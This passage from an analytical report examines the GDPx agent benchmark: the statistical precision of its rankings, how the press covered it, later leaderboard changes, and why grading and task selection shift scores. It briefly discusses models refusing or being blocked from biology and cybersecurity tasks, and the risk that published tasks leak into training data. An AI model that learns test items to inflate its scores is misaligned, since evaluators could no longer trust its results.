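Opus 5.5's score is equivalent to about 25 solved tasks and Carbon's to about 23. Suppose they have 15 solved tasks in common. Then Opus 5.5 alone solved ten tasks and Carbon alone solved eight. If the two models were equally good, each of those 18 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as ten to eight would occur about four times in five. The standard error of the difference is roughly √18/206, or 2.1 percentage points. It would have been 3.1 points if each model had faced its own set of tasks.

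The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Carbon is larger. By late November Astra had scored 19.3, equivalent to about 40 solved tasks and 8.4 points more than Carbon. If the two models again had 15 solved tasks in common, Astra would have solved 25 that Carbon didn't, and Carbon eight that Astra didn't. Equally good models would produce a split that uneven less than once in 200 comparisons.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error, different tasks | Standard error, same tasks |
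|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and Carbon | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Carbon | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

The overlap of 15 tasks is an assumption, but the conclusion about the smaller gap does not depend on it. Even if Opus 5.5 had solved every task that Carbon solved, plus two more, its lead would come from only two tasks. The larger gap is about three standard errors with this overlap and a little over two if the models had no solved tasks in common. It would probably still be distinguishable from noise if unequal weights or similar tasks moderately increased the error.

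This does not mean that Opus 5.5 and Carbon are equally good. With a gap of 1.1 points and a standard error of 2.1, Opus 5.5 could be five points better on this kind of work, or Carbon could be three points better. GDPx would need about 3,500 tasks, 17 times as many as it has, to make a one-point gap twice its standard error if the models disagreed as often as in this example. The highest of twenty noisy scores is also more likely to be too high than too low, because luck helps a model reach the top.

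### Too few tasks in each domain

*Aucun agent IA ne dépasse 12 % sur le nouveau benchmark* (2026) is Le Fil IA's French summary of an article from the AI news site The Decoder. It reports that unnamed observers criticized GDPx for having only a few tasks in each domain and for testing models under different conditions. AI agents wrote the summary and no person read it before publication, so it is weak evidence of exactly what the critics said. Anyone can still check the first criticism with arithmetic, whoever made it.

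Sampling error affects the domain scores much more than the total. With 19 binary tasks and a success rate of 12%, the standard error of a domain score is about 7.5 points. At a success rate of 30%, it is more than 10 points. Kan and colleagues say that Carbon "edges out the win in software engineering", but with so few tasks, that lead may mean very little. This is a problem for GDPx because most buyers need domain scores. A chip company, for example, has no use for an average that includes law and biology.

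The best evidence that the domain scores aren't mostly luck is in the launch post, where Kan and colleagues report that models from the same family sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses across the domains. Related models would not share a profile if luck explained most of the scores. This is good evidence that the scores measure something real about how the models handle these particular tasks. It is weaker evidence about a field as a whole, since two related models may succeed at the same few chip-design tasks and fail at many others that the benchmark doesn't include.

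Kan and colleagues also say they were pleasantly surprised that the overall ranking matches their own impression of the models. This is a reasonable sanity check but weak evidence, because people look harder for errors when a result surprises them unpleasantly.

More tasks would help, and SemiAnalysis is already hiring for a second version of the test. But good tasks are expensive, and 50 careless ones would probably make a domain score worse. A cheaper improvement would be to print a margin of error beside each score and give tied ranks to models the test cannot separate.

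### Unequal test conditions

Le Fil IA does not explain which conditions differ. The most likely differences are the harness and the effort setting, and either could easily shift a score by more than one point. Changing the harness cut Gemini 4 Neon's score on SWE-sweep by about two thirds. GDPx may be less sensitive to the harness, but a much smaller effect would be enough to reverse the order of Opus 5.5 and Carbon.

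No harness or effort setting is perfectly neutral, so the most useful response to the criticism would be to run a few leading models twice on part of the test, once in a common harness and once in their developers' own software. If the models ranked in the same order both times, the criticism would be much weaker.

Safety classifiers also make the comparison uneven, because they block some models from biology, cybersecurity and alignment tasks that other models can attempt. SemiAnalysis acknowledges this and publishes an alternative ranking without those domains.

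### Public and private material

Anyone can see the leaderboard, the results by domain and the average cost per task. The website also has a section for "rollouts", the industry's term for records of an agent's attempts at a task. A chip designer can read one to judge whether the agent really failed or the grading rule rejected a sound design, which the scores alone don't show.

Publishing the tasks themselves could put them in training data, which is also a risk with GDPval. Training on them would have a large effect on scores because the test is so small. If a model learned the answers to ten average-sized binary tasks that it would otherwise have failed, its score would rise by almost five points.

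SemiAnalysis could publish only some of its tasks, as OpenAI did, and report separate scores for the public and private groups. Readers would then have reason to suspect a model that did much better on the published tasks. But splitting the 206 tasks would make both scores even less precise than the current one.

### No human score for comparison

The leaderboard ranks twenty AI models and no human professionals, so readers cannot tell how far 12.0 is from the performance of a competent lawyer or engineer. Strict grading makes it unlikely that a professional would score close to 100. Someone who met each of 20 independent requirements 97% of the time would complete only 54% of such tasks without a mistake. Professionals also rely on colleagues to catch errors, and anyone designing a fair comparison would have to decide whether to allow that.

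SemiAnalysis wanted tasks that the best models rarely solve, and Kan and colleagues believe those models are already pushing the boundaries of human knowledge. If that is true, many good professionals might also fail these tasks, particularly outside their own speciality.

GDPx has no human score for comparison, which matters when people use its results to argue about jobs. A score of 12 could mean that agents are far worse than professionals at this work or, on the hardest tasks, about as good. SemiAnalysis can fairly say that it built GDPx to compare models with each other, which does not require a human score. Recruiting experts in 11 fields to spend hours or days on each task would also be expensive. But even a small trial would help, with perhaps three experts attempting ten tasks in one domain under the same grading rule.

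### The partners' other business

A partner that sold training material to AI developers could have a conflict of interest. SemiAnalysis calls its 14 partners "specialized data partners", and in the same part of the launch post it credits much of the recent improvement in specialist benchmarks to startups that build reinforcement-learning environments. These are simulated workplaces with automatically graded tasks, in which a model practises during training. The wording suggests that some of the partners build such environments, but it does not establish that any of them sells to Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, or that a developer has bought anything resembling a GDPx task.

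If a partner did have such customers, one developer's models might have been trained on tasks by the same writers, graded in the same way. This could change the ranking, because nine domains have a single partner. A rise from 10 to 40 in one of those domains would add 2.7 points to the total, more than twice Opus 5.5's lead over Carbon. The partner would also benefit from low scores for every model, since they would help it sell training material that might raise those scores.

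Practising on realistic chip-design problems may make a model better at chip design, and customers would want the score to reflect that. Practice becomes a problem when the tasks are so close to the test that the improvement doesn't carry over to other work. Having several partners in a domain can help reveal this, because a model that has learned one company's style should do noticeably worse on the others' tasks. Chip design and materials science already allow this check. In the other nine domains, SemiAnalysis would need to add a second partner, or at least publish which developers each partner supplies and whether its contract bars it from selling the GDPx tasks.

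## How the press compared GDPx with Google's own chart in early November

Journalists told two main stories about the first GDPx ranking: Google's Carbon had nearly matched the leader at a third of the cost, and no AI agent could get past 12%. Both stories can be told without Google's launch chart. Of four articles from outside the United States, only TecStudio's *Gemini 4 Carbon perde por pouco para Claude em benchmark* (2026), from a Brazilian technology site, clearly contrasted the chart with GDPx.

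### The first ranking

These were the top eight models on the GDPx website in early November, with the domains that Kan and colleagues say each one led:

| Model | Developer | GDPx score | Domains led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 12.0 | Chip design, hardware design, quant trading |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10.9 | Biology, software engineering |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.6 | Materials science, recursive self-improvement |
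| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 9.0 | Cybersecurity |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 8.5 | — |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 8.4 | — |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 8.2 | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 7.3 | — |

Astra won convincingly in recursive self-improvement and Muse Wonder Full had a meaningful lead in cybersecurity, but Carbon came first in software engineering only by a narrow margin. Carbon also led in biology, which Kan and colleagues think is probably because its safety classifiers are weaker. They name no leader in alignment in their summary of the results. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

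Carbon's cost drew as much attention as its score. TecStudio reported an average cost per task of about $16 for Carbon, $51 for Opus 5.5 and $54 for Astra. With 206 tasks and three attempts at each, the whole test would cost roughly $9,900 in model usage for Carbon, $31,500 for Opus 5.5 and $33,400 for Astra. Argon cost slightly less per task than Carbon and scored 3.6 points lower, or about seven fewer solved tasks.

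SemiAnalysis also plots score against cost to find the models that no cheaper model beats. Kan and colleagues wrote that Opus 5.5 leads at the expensive end, OpenAI leads in the middle, and GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek compete at the cheap end. They added that Carbon's appearance was "worth watching closely". Astra did badly by this measure because Opus 5.5 and Carbon both scored higher and cost less.

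The $16 figure may understate Carbon's usual cost. Artificial Analysis reported on 28 October that Google was offering a 50% launch discount with no confirmed end date, and used the standard price in its own charts. TecStudio does not say which price the $16 is based on. If it was the discounted price, an attempt would cost about $32 at the standard price, or 63% of the cost of Opus 5.5, and "a third of the cost" would be wrong once the discount ended.

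### Nearly as good at a third of the cost

TecStudio published its article less than 14 hours after SemiAnalysis' launch post, under the headline (translated) "Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly loses to Claude in benchmark, but wins on cost". TecStudio concluded that anyone looking for the best value among leading models had a new option to consider, although most customers could not use Carbon until 10 November.

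A day later, HelenTech, a Japanese site that covers Chromebooks and other Google products, published *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位*. The headline included Carbon's second place and its cost of just over $16 per task. The article reported that Carbon and Opus 5.5 differed slightly in score and roughly threefold in cost.

The two articles are alike because both drew on a report of 2 November by 9to5Google, an American site that covers Google. TecStudio names that report as its source, and HelenTech links to it. Both articles list the same six GDPx domains in the same order, beginning with finance and materials science, and both leave out chip design, which comes first on SemiAnalysis' own list. HelenTech also linked to the ranking that SemiAnalysis had posted on X, so its writer could check the scores and costs directly. But the agreement between the two articles adds little evidence for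 the cost figures, because they all come from SemiAnalysis.

The coverage of cost is fair as a comparison of Carbon with Opus 5.5. At the reported prices, Opus 5.5 costs about $35 more per attempt, and this threefold difference is probably too large to be chance. Opus 5.5 scored 1.1 points higher, but 206 tasks are too few to confirm a difference that small.

This account is weaker once other models are included. GPT-6.1 Sol is a plausible direct competitor to Carbon, although TecStudio wrote that none offered the same compromise between performance and price. Sol scored 8.4, and Kan and colleagues' chart appears to place it among the models that no cheaper model beats, which would mean that it costs less than Carbon. Sol also overtakes Carbon in the alternative ranking that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment. On the eight remaining domains, Carbon may be both weaker and more expensive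 than Sol.

Both articles reported the alternative ranking, in which Astra comes first. HelenTech explained that the safety measures on the Claude and GPT models affect the order. TecStudio left out this reason, so its readers could not tell why removing three subjects helped OpenAI so much.

A box near the top of TecStudio's article also reverses the cost comparison. It gives Carbon's cost relative to Opus 5.5 as "3x", when it is a little under one third. The main text gives the comparison correctly.

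### No agent past 12%

On 3 November, Tamindir, a Turkish software-download site, reported in its headline that the best AI agent had failed to score above 12% on a new test. In the summary underneath, it added that Carbon had come second at a third of the cost.

That summary also wrongly described the score as a completion rate. A more carefully worded list of key points further down put Opus 5.5 first with 12%.

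The Decoder took the same angle. Judging by the title in the web address, its article reported that no AI agent "scores above 12 percent", which was accurate at the time. Le Fil IA's machine-written French summary of 5 November misreported the score as a 12% success rate and concluded that even the best models fail the great majority of realistic assignments. The mistake may have arisen in the summary rather than in The Decoder's article.

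SemiAnalysis encouraged this story. Kan and colleagues opened their discussion of the results by writing that "even the best model scores just 12%", to show that the test was hard enough for leading models. That difficulty was a selling point for a new benchmark, but a newspaper reader could easily take the sentence as a judgment of AI agents in general.

The 12% limit applied only to the average. Some domain scores were probably much higher, since the axis on Kan and colleagues' chart of scores by domain runs to 40. An agent can be somewhat useful in one field and useless in another, which the average doesn't show.

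The low average is also partly due to how SemiAnalysis designed the test. Kan and colleagues discuss what it takes to write a finance or cybersecurity task that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. Suppose agents could do 70% of the work in some profession, and a benchmark took its tasks only from the other 30%. The agents would score close to zero, and the score would not measure their ability to do the 70%. GDPx tasks may well be realistic, but they are not a random sample of professional work, so the claim that agents usually fail on realistic assignments is too broad.

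Le Fil IA's commentary described the 12% as the gap between knowing how to answer and knowing how to finish a real job. This is plausible, since a long task gives an agent many more chances to fail than a single question does. But GDPx cannot measure that gap, because it doesn't test whether the same models can answer short questions on the same subjects. An agent could fail a chip-design task because it lost track of the work or because it never knew enough about chips.

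Le Fil IA also took the small difference between Opus 5.5 and Carbon as a sign that the big AI companies remain very close to each other. They may be, but GDPx is too imprecise to establish it. Le Fil IA did advise caution about the exact numbers, but said their general size should still temper promises to hand whole occupations to an agent within a year.

The 12% ceiling lasted less than four weeks. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in Kan and colleagues' second report with a score of 19.3.

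### Google's chart beside GDPx

TecStudio printed both charts and noted in the caption to Google's that Carbon beat Astra and Opus 5.5 in several areas. It compared the charts explicitly near the end of the article, in a passage mainly about Argon, where the writer observed that results can look quite different depending on the benchmark. The article showed that Google's chart and GDPx had different winners, but did not explain that the two used different tasks and grading rules.

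Since TecStudio credits both images to 9to5Google, the American site almost certainly published the two charts together first, and it may have drawn the contrast first too. The other three articles gave Google's chart much less prominence, if they mentioned it at all:

- HelenTech linked to Google's announcement of Carbon, but its headline, introduction and account of the scores were about GDPx.
- Tamindir kept to GDPx in its headline, summary and key points.
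- Le Fil IA contrasted GDPx with the usual rankings, which it called often saturated, and did not mention Google's chart.

One of the four articles clearly made the contrast, and it retold 9to5Google's article. Another also drew on 9to5Google, and a third drew on The Decoder. Someone who searched for news of GDPx in several languages would have found coverage that looked wide and independent, though much of it came from two articles. Four articles are a small sample, and other outlets may have handled the comparison better.

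TecStudio made two mistakes that exaggerated the conflict. It called the figures in Google's chart "internal benchmarks", although many of the tests were public and some of the scores came from outside testers. It also began by saying that Carbon did not lead the rankings, but Artificial Analysis had put Carbon first on its general index five days earlier, with the best score on four of the index's nine tests.

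With Artificial Analysis' result, one independent firm had ranked Carbon first and another had ranked it second, so the contrast is hard to explain just by a developer's chart flattering its own model. The two firms' findings were also closer than those rankings suggest. Artificial Analysis reported that Carbon did not lead in coding or knowledge work, and Opus 5.5 beat Carbon by 62 to 59 on its index of coding agents. Kan and colleagues called Carbon the only model "in the same ballpark as Opus and Astra".

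The two firms disagreed far more about some other models. Artificial Analysis rated xAI's Grok 4.7 at 1,638 and Carbon at 1,609 on AA-Briefcase, its test of office work. On GDPx, Grok 4.7 scored 3.9, little more than a third of Carbon's score. Google had no part in either result, so a developer's choice of tests cannot explain the difference.

### Google's response

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded to GDPx by praising tests with headroom and pointing to Carbon's cost. Both points suited Google, because a score of 10.9 looks like early progress on a test with headroom, and cost was Carbon's clearest advantage over Opus 5.5 and Astra. They were also reasonable, provided the cost advantage did not depend on a temporary discount.

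Google's chart included a test with about as much room for improvement as GDPx. Carbon narrowly beat Astra on the coding test SWE-sweep with a score of 9.6%, lower than its score on GDPx. A journalist writing about the limits of AI agents could have reported that "no model reaches 10%" using the chart Google published to promote Carbon.

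## How the newer models did on GDPx in late November

GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx in late November with a score of 19.3, 7.3 points above the best score at the start of the month. Google's Carbon fell from second place to fifth, though its score was unchanged. Neon, the newer Google model that many users were praising, came sixth.

Kan and colleagues gave these scores in their report of 26 November. The last column comes from the first leaderboard:

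| Rank | Model | GDPx score | Score of the version before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3 | 9.6 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4 | 8.5 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9 | — |
| 6 | Gemini 4 Neon | 10.1 | — |

Carbon was the highest-ranked model from any company other than OpenAI and Anthropic, so those two companies also held third and fourth place. One of those places presumably went to Opus 5.5, since its score of 12.0 is still higher than Carbon's, and the other probably went to GPT-6.2 Sol.

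The report also covers new models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot. Both must have ranked below Neon, so neither can have scored more than 10.1. They could still have improved a lot on the companies' older models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3, which had scored between 2.7 and 3.9, judging by the order of models on Kan and colleagues' website in early November.

### The rise from 12.0 to 19.3

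The top score rose by the equivalent of about 15 solved tasks in under four weeks. The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic each scored roughly twice as high as their previous versions.

The top score rose in two jumps, one for each new model, rather than at a steady rate. The timing of the jumps depended on when the companies chose to release the models. The companies had probably done most of the training before GDPx existed, so they are unlikely to have tuned the models specifically to this test.

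Weaker safety classifiers probably made little difference to Astra's score. Kan and colleagues found that the classifiers on GPT-6.2 Astra are weaker than those on GPT-6 Astra, which could also have raised the score without making the model more capable. But they add that the new model itself refuses the tasks that the old classifiers blocked.

A second tester, Artificial Analysis, found a clear improvement. In its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on its general index, and the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra.

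### Astra's weakness in software engineering

Astra came first, although the subtitle of Kan and colleagues' report calls it "bad at SWE" (software engineering). Even if Astra had scored zero in software engineering, an average of 21.2 in the other ten domains would have been enough for its overall score of 19.3.

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had a milder form of the same weakness. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used indexes from the research group Epoch AI that combine results from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

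GPT-6 Astra had the best score on the coding test FrontierSWE 2 in Google's own launch chart for Carbon, so "bad" may mean bad relative to how well Astra does elsewhere. The GDPx result is also based on one partner's short list of tasks.

### OpenAI's lead on cost

In early November, six models on the GDPx website scored at least as high as every cheaper model: Opus 5.5, Carbon, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and three from OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna). By 26 November, Kan and colleagues reported that OpenAI had all the best combinations of cost and score except at the very cheapest end, where DeepSeek "just barely sneaks in".

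This overturned the most popular story about the first ranking, that Carbon nearly matched the leader at a third of the cost. Carbon could only have lost its place if an OpenAI model, most likely GPT-6.2 Sol, scored at least as well without costing more per task. Fable 5.2 also missed out despite ranking second, so Astra, which scored 2.9 points higher, must have cost no more per task.

OpenAI's price cuts are part of the explanation. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. The price of cached input, meaning text the model has already processed, fell 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40. Cached input matters a great deal for agents because an agent usually rereads the record of its earlier steps at each new step.

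Artificial Analysis had found much the same pattern on its general index nine days before the GDPx report. OpenAI had most of the best combinations of cost and score, and Anthropic and Meta had the rest. Anthropic was certain to have at least one, because Fable 5.2 had the highest score on that index and no cheaper model could beat it. On GDPx, Astra was certain to be included because it had the highest score there.

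### Neon's score

Google marketed Neon as a faster, cheaper model, not as a replacement for Carbon, so Neon's slightly lower GDPx score is roughly what one would expect. The 0.8-point gap is also too small to show which model is better, and Artificial Analysis had put Neon one point ahead on its general index.

Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app, according to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026), so the relevant comparison for the app's users may be with Argon, which scored 7.3 on GDPx. Artificial Analysis measured about 21 minutes per task for Neon and 36 for Carbon, although Neon generated about 15% more text.

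Kan and colleagues call Neon an impressive improvement that is "still overrated", linking to posts on X that declare it the best model in the world. They conclude that Gemini is "decisively behind" Anthropic and OpenAI in nearly every domain of the test. The exception is biology, where they think Neon came first mainly because the other two companies' models refused more of the tasks. If they are right, Neon's rank in biology overstates its ability relative to those models.

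The scores contradict the claim that Neon is the best model in the world, at least for the kind of work in GDPx. Neon was 9.2 points behind Astra and 6.3 behind Fable 5.2, and both gaps are probably too large to be luck. But it is too strong to say that Opus 5.5 beat Neon "decisively", because if its score was still 12.0, it led by only 1.9 points, or about four tasks.

GDPx also doesn't support the more modest claim that Neon offers good value, since Neon did not have one of the best combinations of cost and score.

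### The withdrawn prediction about Google

SemiAnalysis had been far more negative about Google in the summer. On 7 August, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote of Google DeepMind's "long term failure" in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*. GCP is Google's cloud business, whose revenue had more than doubled in a year. On 5 August, Google had announced an overhaul of the laboratory's leadership. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and former chief executive, had stepped back from daily operations. Jeff Dean, one of the leaders of Gemini, was leaving to start a company, and three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, were also leaving.

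Kan and colleagues withdraw the prediction and say that DeepMind's progress has sped up over the past few months. They also consider Neon much stronger against its current rivals than Gemini 3.8 Flash, an earlier Google model, was against its rivals at the time.

They may have conceded too much. Google announced the first Gemini 4 model less than eight weeks after the August article, so Dean and his colleagues were probably still at the company for much of the work on it. The Gemini 4 models show that Google was in better shape in August than SemiAnalysis thought, but they are weak evidence about the long-term question of how the lab will do without the people who left.

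### The dispute over user impressions

By late November, many people on X were praising Neon and complaining about Astra, although GDPx ranked Astra higher. Kan and colleagues think the ranking is right. They believe that most people posting do not work on problems hard enough to show what the best models can do. If two models can both finish a job, the user will prefer the one that is nicer to work with.

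They agree with the critics that OpenAI's new models are "extremely unpleasant to work with". They think this is because OpenAI relied very heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and had poor data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses. A model trained this way could become very good at finishing hard tasks without learning to explain itself or follow a user's preferences. The theory is plausible, but it is a guess by outsiders about how OpenAI trains its models.

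Some of the praise for Neon fits SemiAnalysis' argument well. Thompson (2026), in *See what 5 builders are making with Gemini 4 Neon*, a Google post, presented users' projects such as a glowing 3D Earth, animated butterflies and an interactive black hole. These demonstrations are attractive but have little in common with designing a chip. Haynes (2026), in *I Blind-Tested 3 Gemini Models On Real SEO Questions*, compared answers about search-engine marketing without knowing which model had written them, and Neon won five of the six rounds. The blind design removes any bias towards the newest model. But the other two models were Hydrogen and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the result doesn't show whether Neon is better than Astra or Fable.

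Speed may also make Neon seem more capable than it is. *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises the blogger micjm's analysis of Agent Duel, a site where people vote between two anonymous models. Speed influenced the votes nearly as much as ability did, largely because people often voted before the answers were complete. Neon produced 127 tokens per second and Carbon produced 46. After adjusting for speed, micjm projected a rating of 1,066 for Neon and gave Opus 5.5 a rating of 1,078. Under the standard formula for such ratings, Neon would win about 48% of votes against Opus 5.5.

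Other users had given Neon harder work than animated butterflies. *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (Copes, 2026) draws on a 32-minute video review by Theo, a developer who had used Neon nonstop on real projects in the coding tool T3 Code. The jobs included debugging a slow server, finding a bug in T3 Code itself, and making a program called TS-Rust smaller and faster. This is ordinary professional work with many steps, but it is one person's experience, and Copes also lists places where Neon fell short.

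Copes also points to SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning with trick questions, on which Neon came second and Astra only 17th:

| Model | SimpleBench score | Average output tokens per question | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94.9% | 537 | $5.15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 94.4% | 2,385 | $7.99 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 92.6% | 7,456 | $16.21 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.7% | 520 | $1.23 |
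| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 575 | $2.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 77.3% | 69 | $0.96 |

Astra finished below the human baseline of 83.7% on questions that need no specialist knowledge, which counts against SemiAnalysis' claim that Astra and Fable are "decisively above all other models in terms of raw intelligence". Astra wrote only about one thirty-fifth as much as Neon before answering, so more reasoning might have helped. But longer reasoning can't fully explain Google's success on the test, because Argon beat Opus 5.5 with slightly fewer tokens.

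SimpleBench is also a poor guide to long professional tasks. Argon did almost as well on it as Neon but scored well below Opus 5.5 on GDPx. Neon is only one point below the best human score of 95.4%, so the test has little room left to separate the leading models.

Artificial Analysis' comparison of coding agents is better evidence for Neon because it involves long tasks. Neon scored 59 in Google's Antigravity CLI, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 58 in Claude Code. Neon cost $6.86 per task, less than half of Fable's $15.47. On these results, a programmer could reasonably prefer Neon to Fable for its ability rather than its pleasant manner.

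GDPx suggests another explanation for the complaints about Astra. Many public reviewers of models, including Copes and Theo, are programmers, and SemiAnalysis singles out software engineering as Astra's weak point. These programmers could be giving Astra difficult work and judging it correctly, but wrongly assuming that it is just as weak in materials science or quantitative trading. If so, much of the disagreement comes from people having different fields in mind, and the difficulty of their work matters less than SemiAnalysis thinks.

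SemiAnalysis has also been inconsistent about how much weight it gives people's impressions of the models. Kan and colleagues cited their own staff's impressions in the test's favour when the first ranking matched them, but when the second ranking clashed with other people's impressions, they concluded that those people's work was too easy. They could reply that their staff use the models for harder problems. A fairer check would be to ask specialists in several GDPx domains to compare Neon and Astra on their own unsolved problems, without knowing which model was which.

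### Little response to the second report

The second report seems to have drawn no press coverage and no public reply from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The first had drawn articles in several languages and a comment from Pichai. SemiAnalysis published the second report on the evening before Thanksgiving in the United States, which can't have helped. It was also an update to a test journalists had already covered, and its headline result was harder to turn into a story about the limits of AI agents.

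## Why a model can score high on one test and low on another

GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6 on GDPx, although OpenAI had launched it with near-perfect results on other difficult tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test). OpenAI describes all three tests as saturated. Much of this gap comes from the test designers' decisions, and published results show how large some of the effects are.

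### Tasks chosen to be hard

SemiAnalysis looked for tasks that the best models rarely solve, which largely determined in advance how high the scores would be. The scores can still rank models if the selection did not put some models at a disadvantage.

A model may score lower on one test than on another partly because of how the tasks were chosen. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated small organisation, used coding agents to generate candidate tasks, tried these on four models, and kept only the tasks that at least one of the four had failed at least once. It then evaluated eleven models, including three of those four and a newer version of the other. The paper warns that this selection may favour the remaining seven.

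Suppose two equally good models each solve 50 of 100 candidate tasks, including 35 that both solve. If the designers keep only the 50 tasks that model A failed, model A starts at zero, while model B solves 15 and scores 30%. On a second try, A would do a little better because some of its failures were bad luck, but B would still look much stronger.

Kan and colleagues name GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 when they explain how hard it is to write tasks that leading models rarely solve. If their partners chose tasks by testing drafts on those two models, the selection put both at a disadvantage against Carbon, which Google announced only days before GDPx appeared. Carbon's second place would then slightly overstate its ability, and Opus 5.5's lead over it would be slightly too small. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would also have benefited, though probably less than Carbon, because new versions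 tend to share their predecessors' weaknesses.

### Credit only for finished work

An agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 80% of the time will meet all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). It therefore scores 80% under partial grading and about 11% under binary grading.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) measured both for the same coding agents. The benchmark has 101 development assignments in 101 real software projects. Each assignment places an agent in a simulated engineering firm with 26 colleagues, and the agent has to find out what they want before building it. According to a German-language report on the benchmark, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent starts with a note of about 200 words, a project board, old documents and chat histories. The important requirements are spread over six colleagues on average, and some of the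 evidence conflicts. The agent has eight hours to ask questions, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. A typical reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

An assignment counts as complete only if the agent's code passes every test. These are the top three of the eleven models:

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
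| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Opus 5.5 leads in one column and Astra in the other. The differences are too small to matter, but they show that changing the grading rule can reverse a ranking.

The researchers also gave Astra and Seed Evolving the full requirements at the start, so that they no longer had to ask anyone for them. The share of tests that Astra passed rose to almost 79%, but it completed exactly as many assignments as before, 8%. Its original results are about what one would expect if each assignment had five or six independent requirements. If that were the case, meeting each requirement 79% of the time should have raised completion to roughly 27%. The extra passes must have come in assignments where something else still failed, which suggests that most assignments contain at least one part that Astra gets wrong even when it has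 the full requirements. A model can therefore pass most of the tests and still complete few assignments, because completing an assignment requires getting even its hardest part right.

Opus 5.5 made mistakes at several stages. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. According to Cornelißen, this is partly because it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. In 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, Opus 5.5 had the requirement but still failed to meet it. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests.

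The simulated colleagues are a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. A human colleague who had promised an answer might send it without being asked again, which would help an agent that forgets to follow up. But this weakness of the simulation cannot explain the failures that remained when Astra had the full requirements from the start.

*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap on Stripe's test of payment integrations. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

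### Office work with thousands of files

The contrast is even greater in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of office work. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four projects, each representing several weeks of work in a field such as data science, product management or corporate strategy. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey developed the tasks over months. An agent has to find what it needs in a collection that includes more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, then produce something like a financial model or a board presentation.

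The leader in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, satisfied every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Searching through files was part of the difficulty. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the task instructions, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

The headline result for AA-Briefcase is a rating that combines these checks with pairwise grading of the analysis and presentation. The rating compares models with each other, so a model can rate highly even if all of them leave most tasks unfinished. For its general index, Artificial Analysis now converts the rating to a scale of 0 to 100 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Under this formula, Fable 5's June rating would have become a score of more than 40, based on the same work that produced the 3% figure.

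The 3%, or the equivalent figure for a newer model, is the relevant number for a manager who wants to send a board presentation without checking it. The rating is more useful to someone choosing which of two models to use for first drafts.

### High scores under strict grading

Strict grading does not always lead to low scores. In *ORGWorld*, Wong (2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays. The agent uses nine business systems, follows a company handbook and works with 15 simulated colleagues. It has routine duties and a larger project, parts of which only colleagues can complete, and new events keep arriving. A workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Fable 5.2 still solved 69.6% of the workdays, and Carbon solved 55.4%.

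Carbon's ORGWorld score is five times its GDPx score, even though GDPx gives partial credit in some domains and ORGWorld gives none. The most likely explanation is that individual steps in ORGWorld are easier. Answering an ORGWorld request requires remembering the handbook and following it carefully, while a GDPx chip design may require an idea the model cannot come up with.

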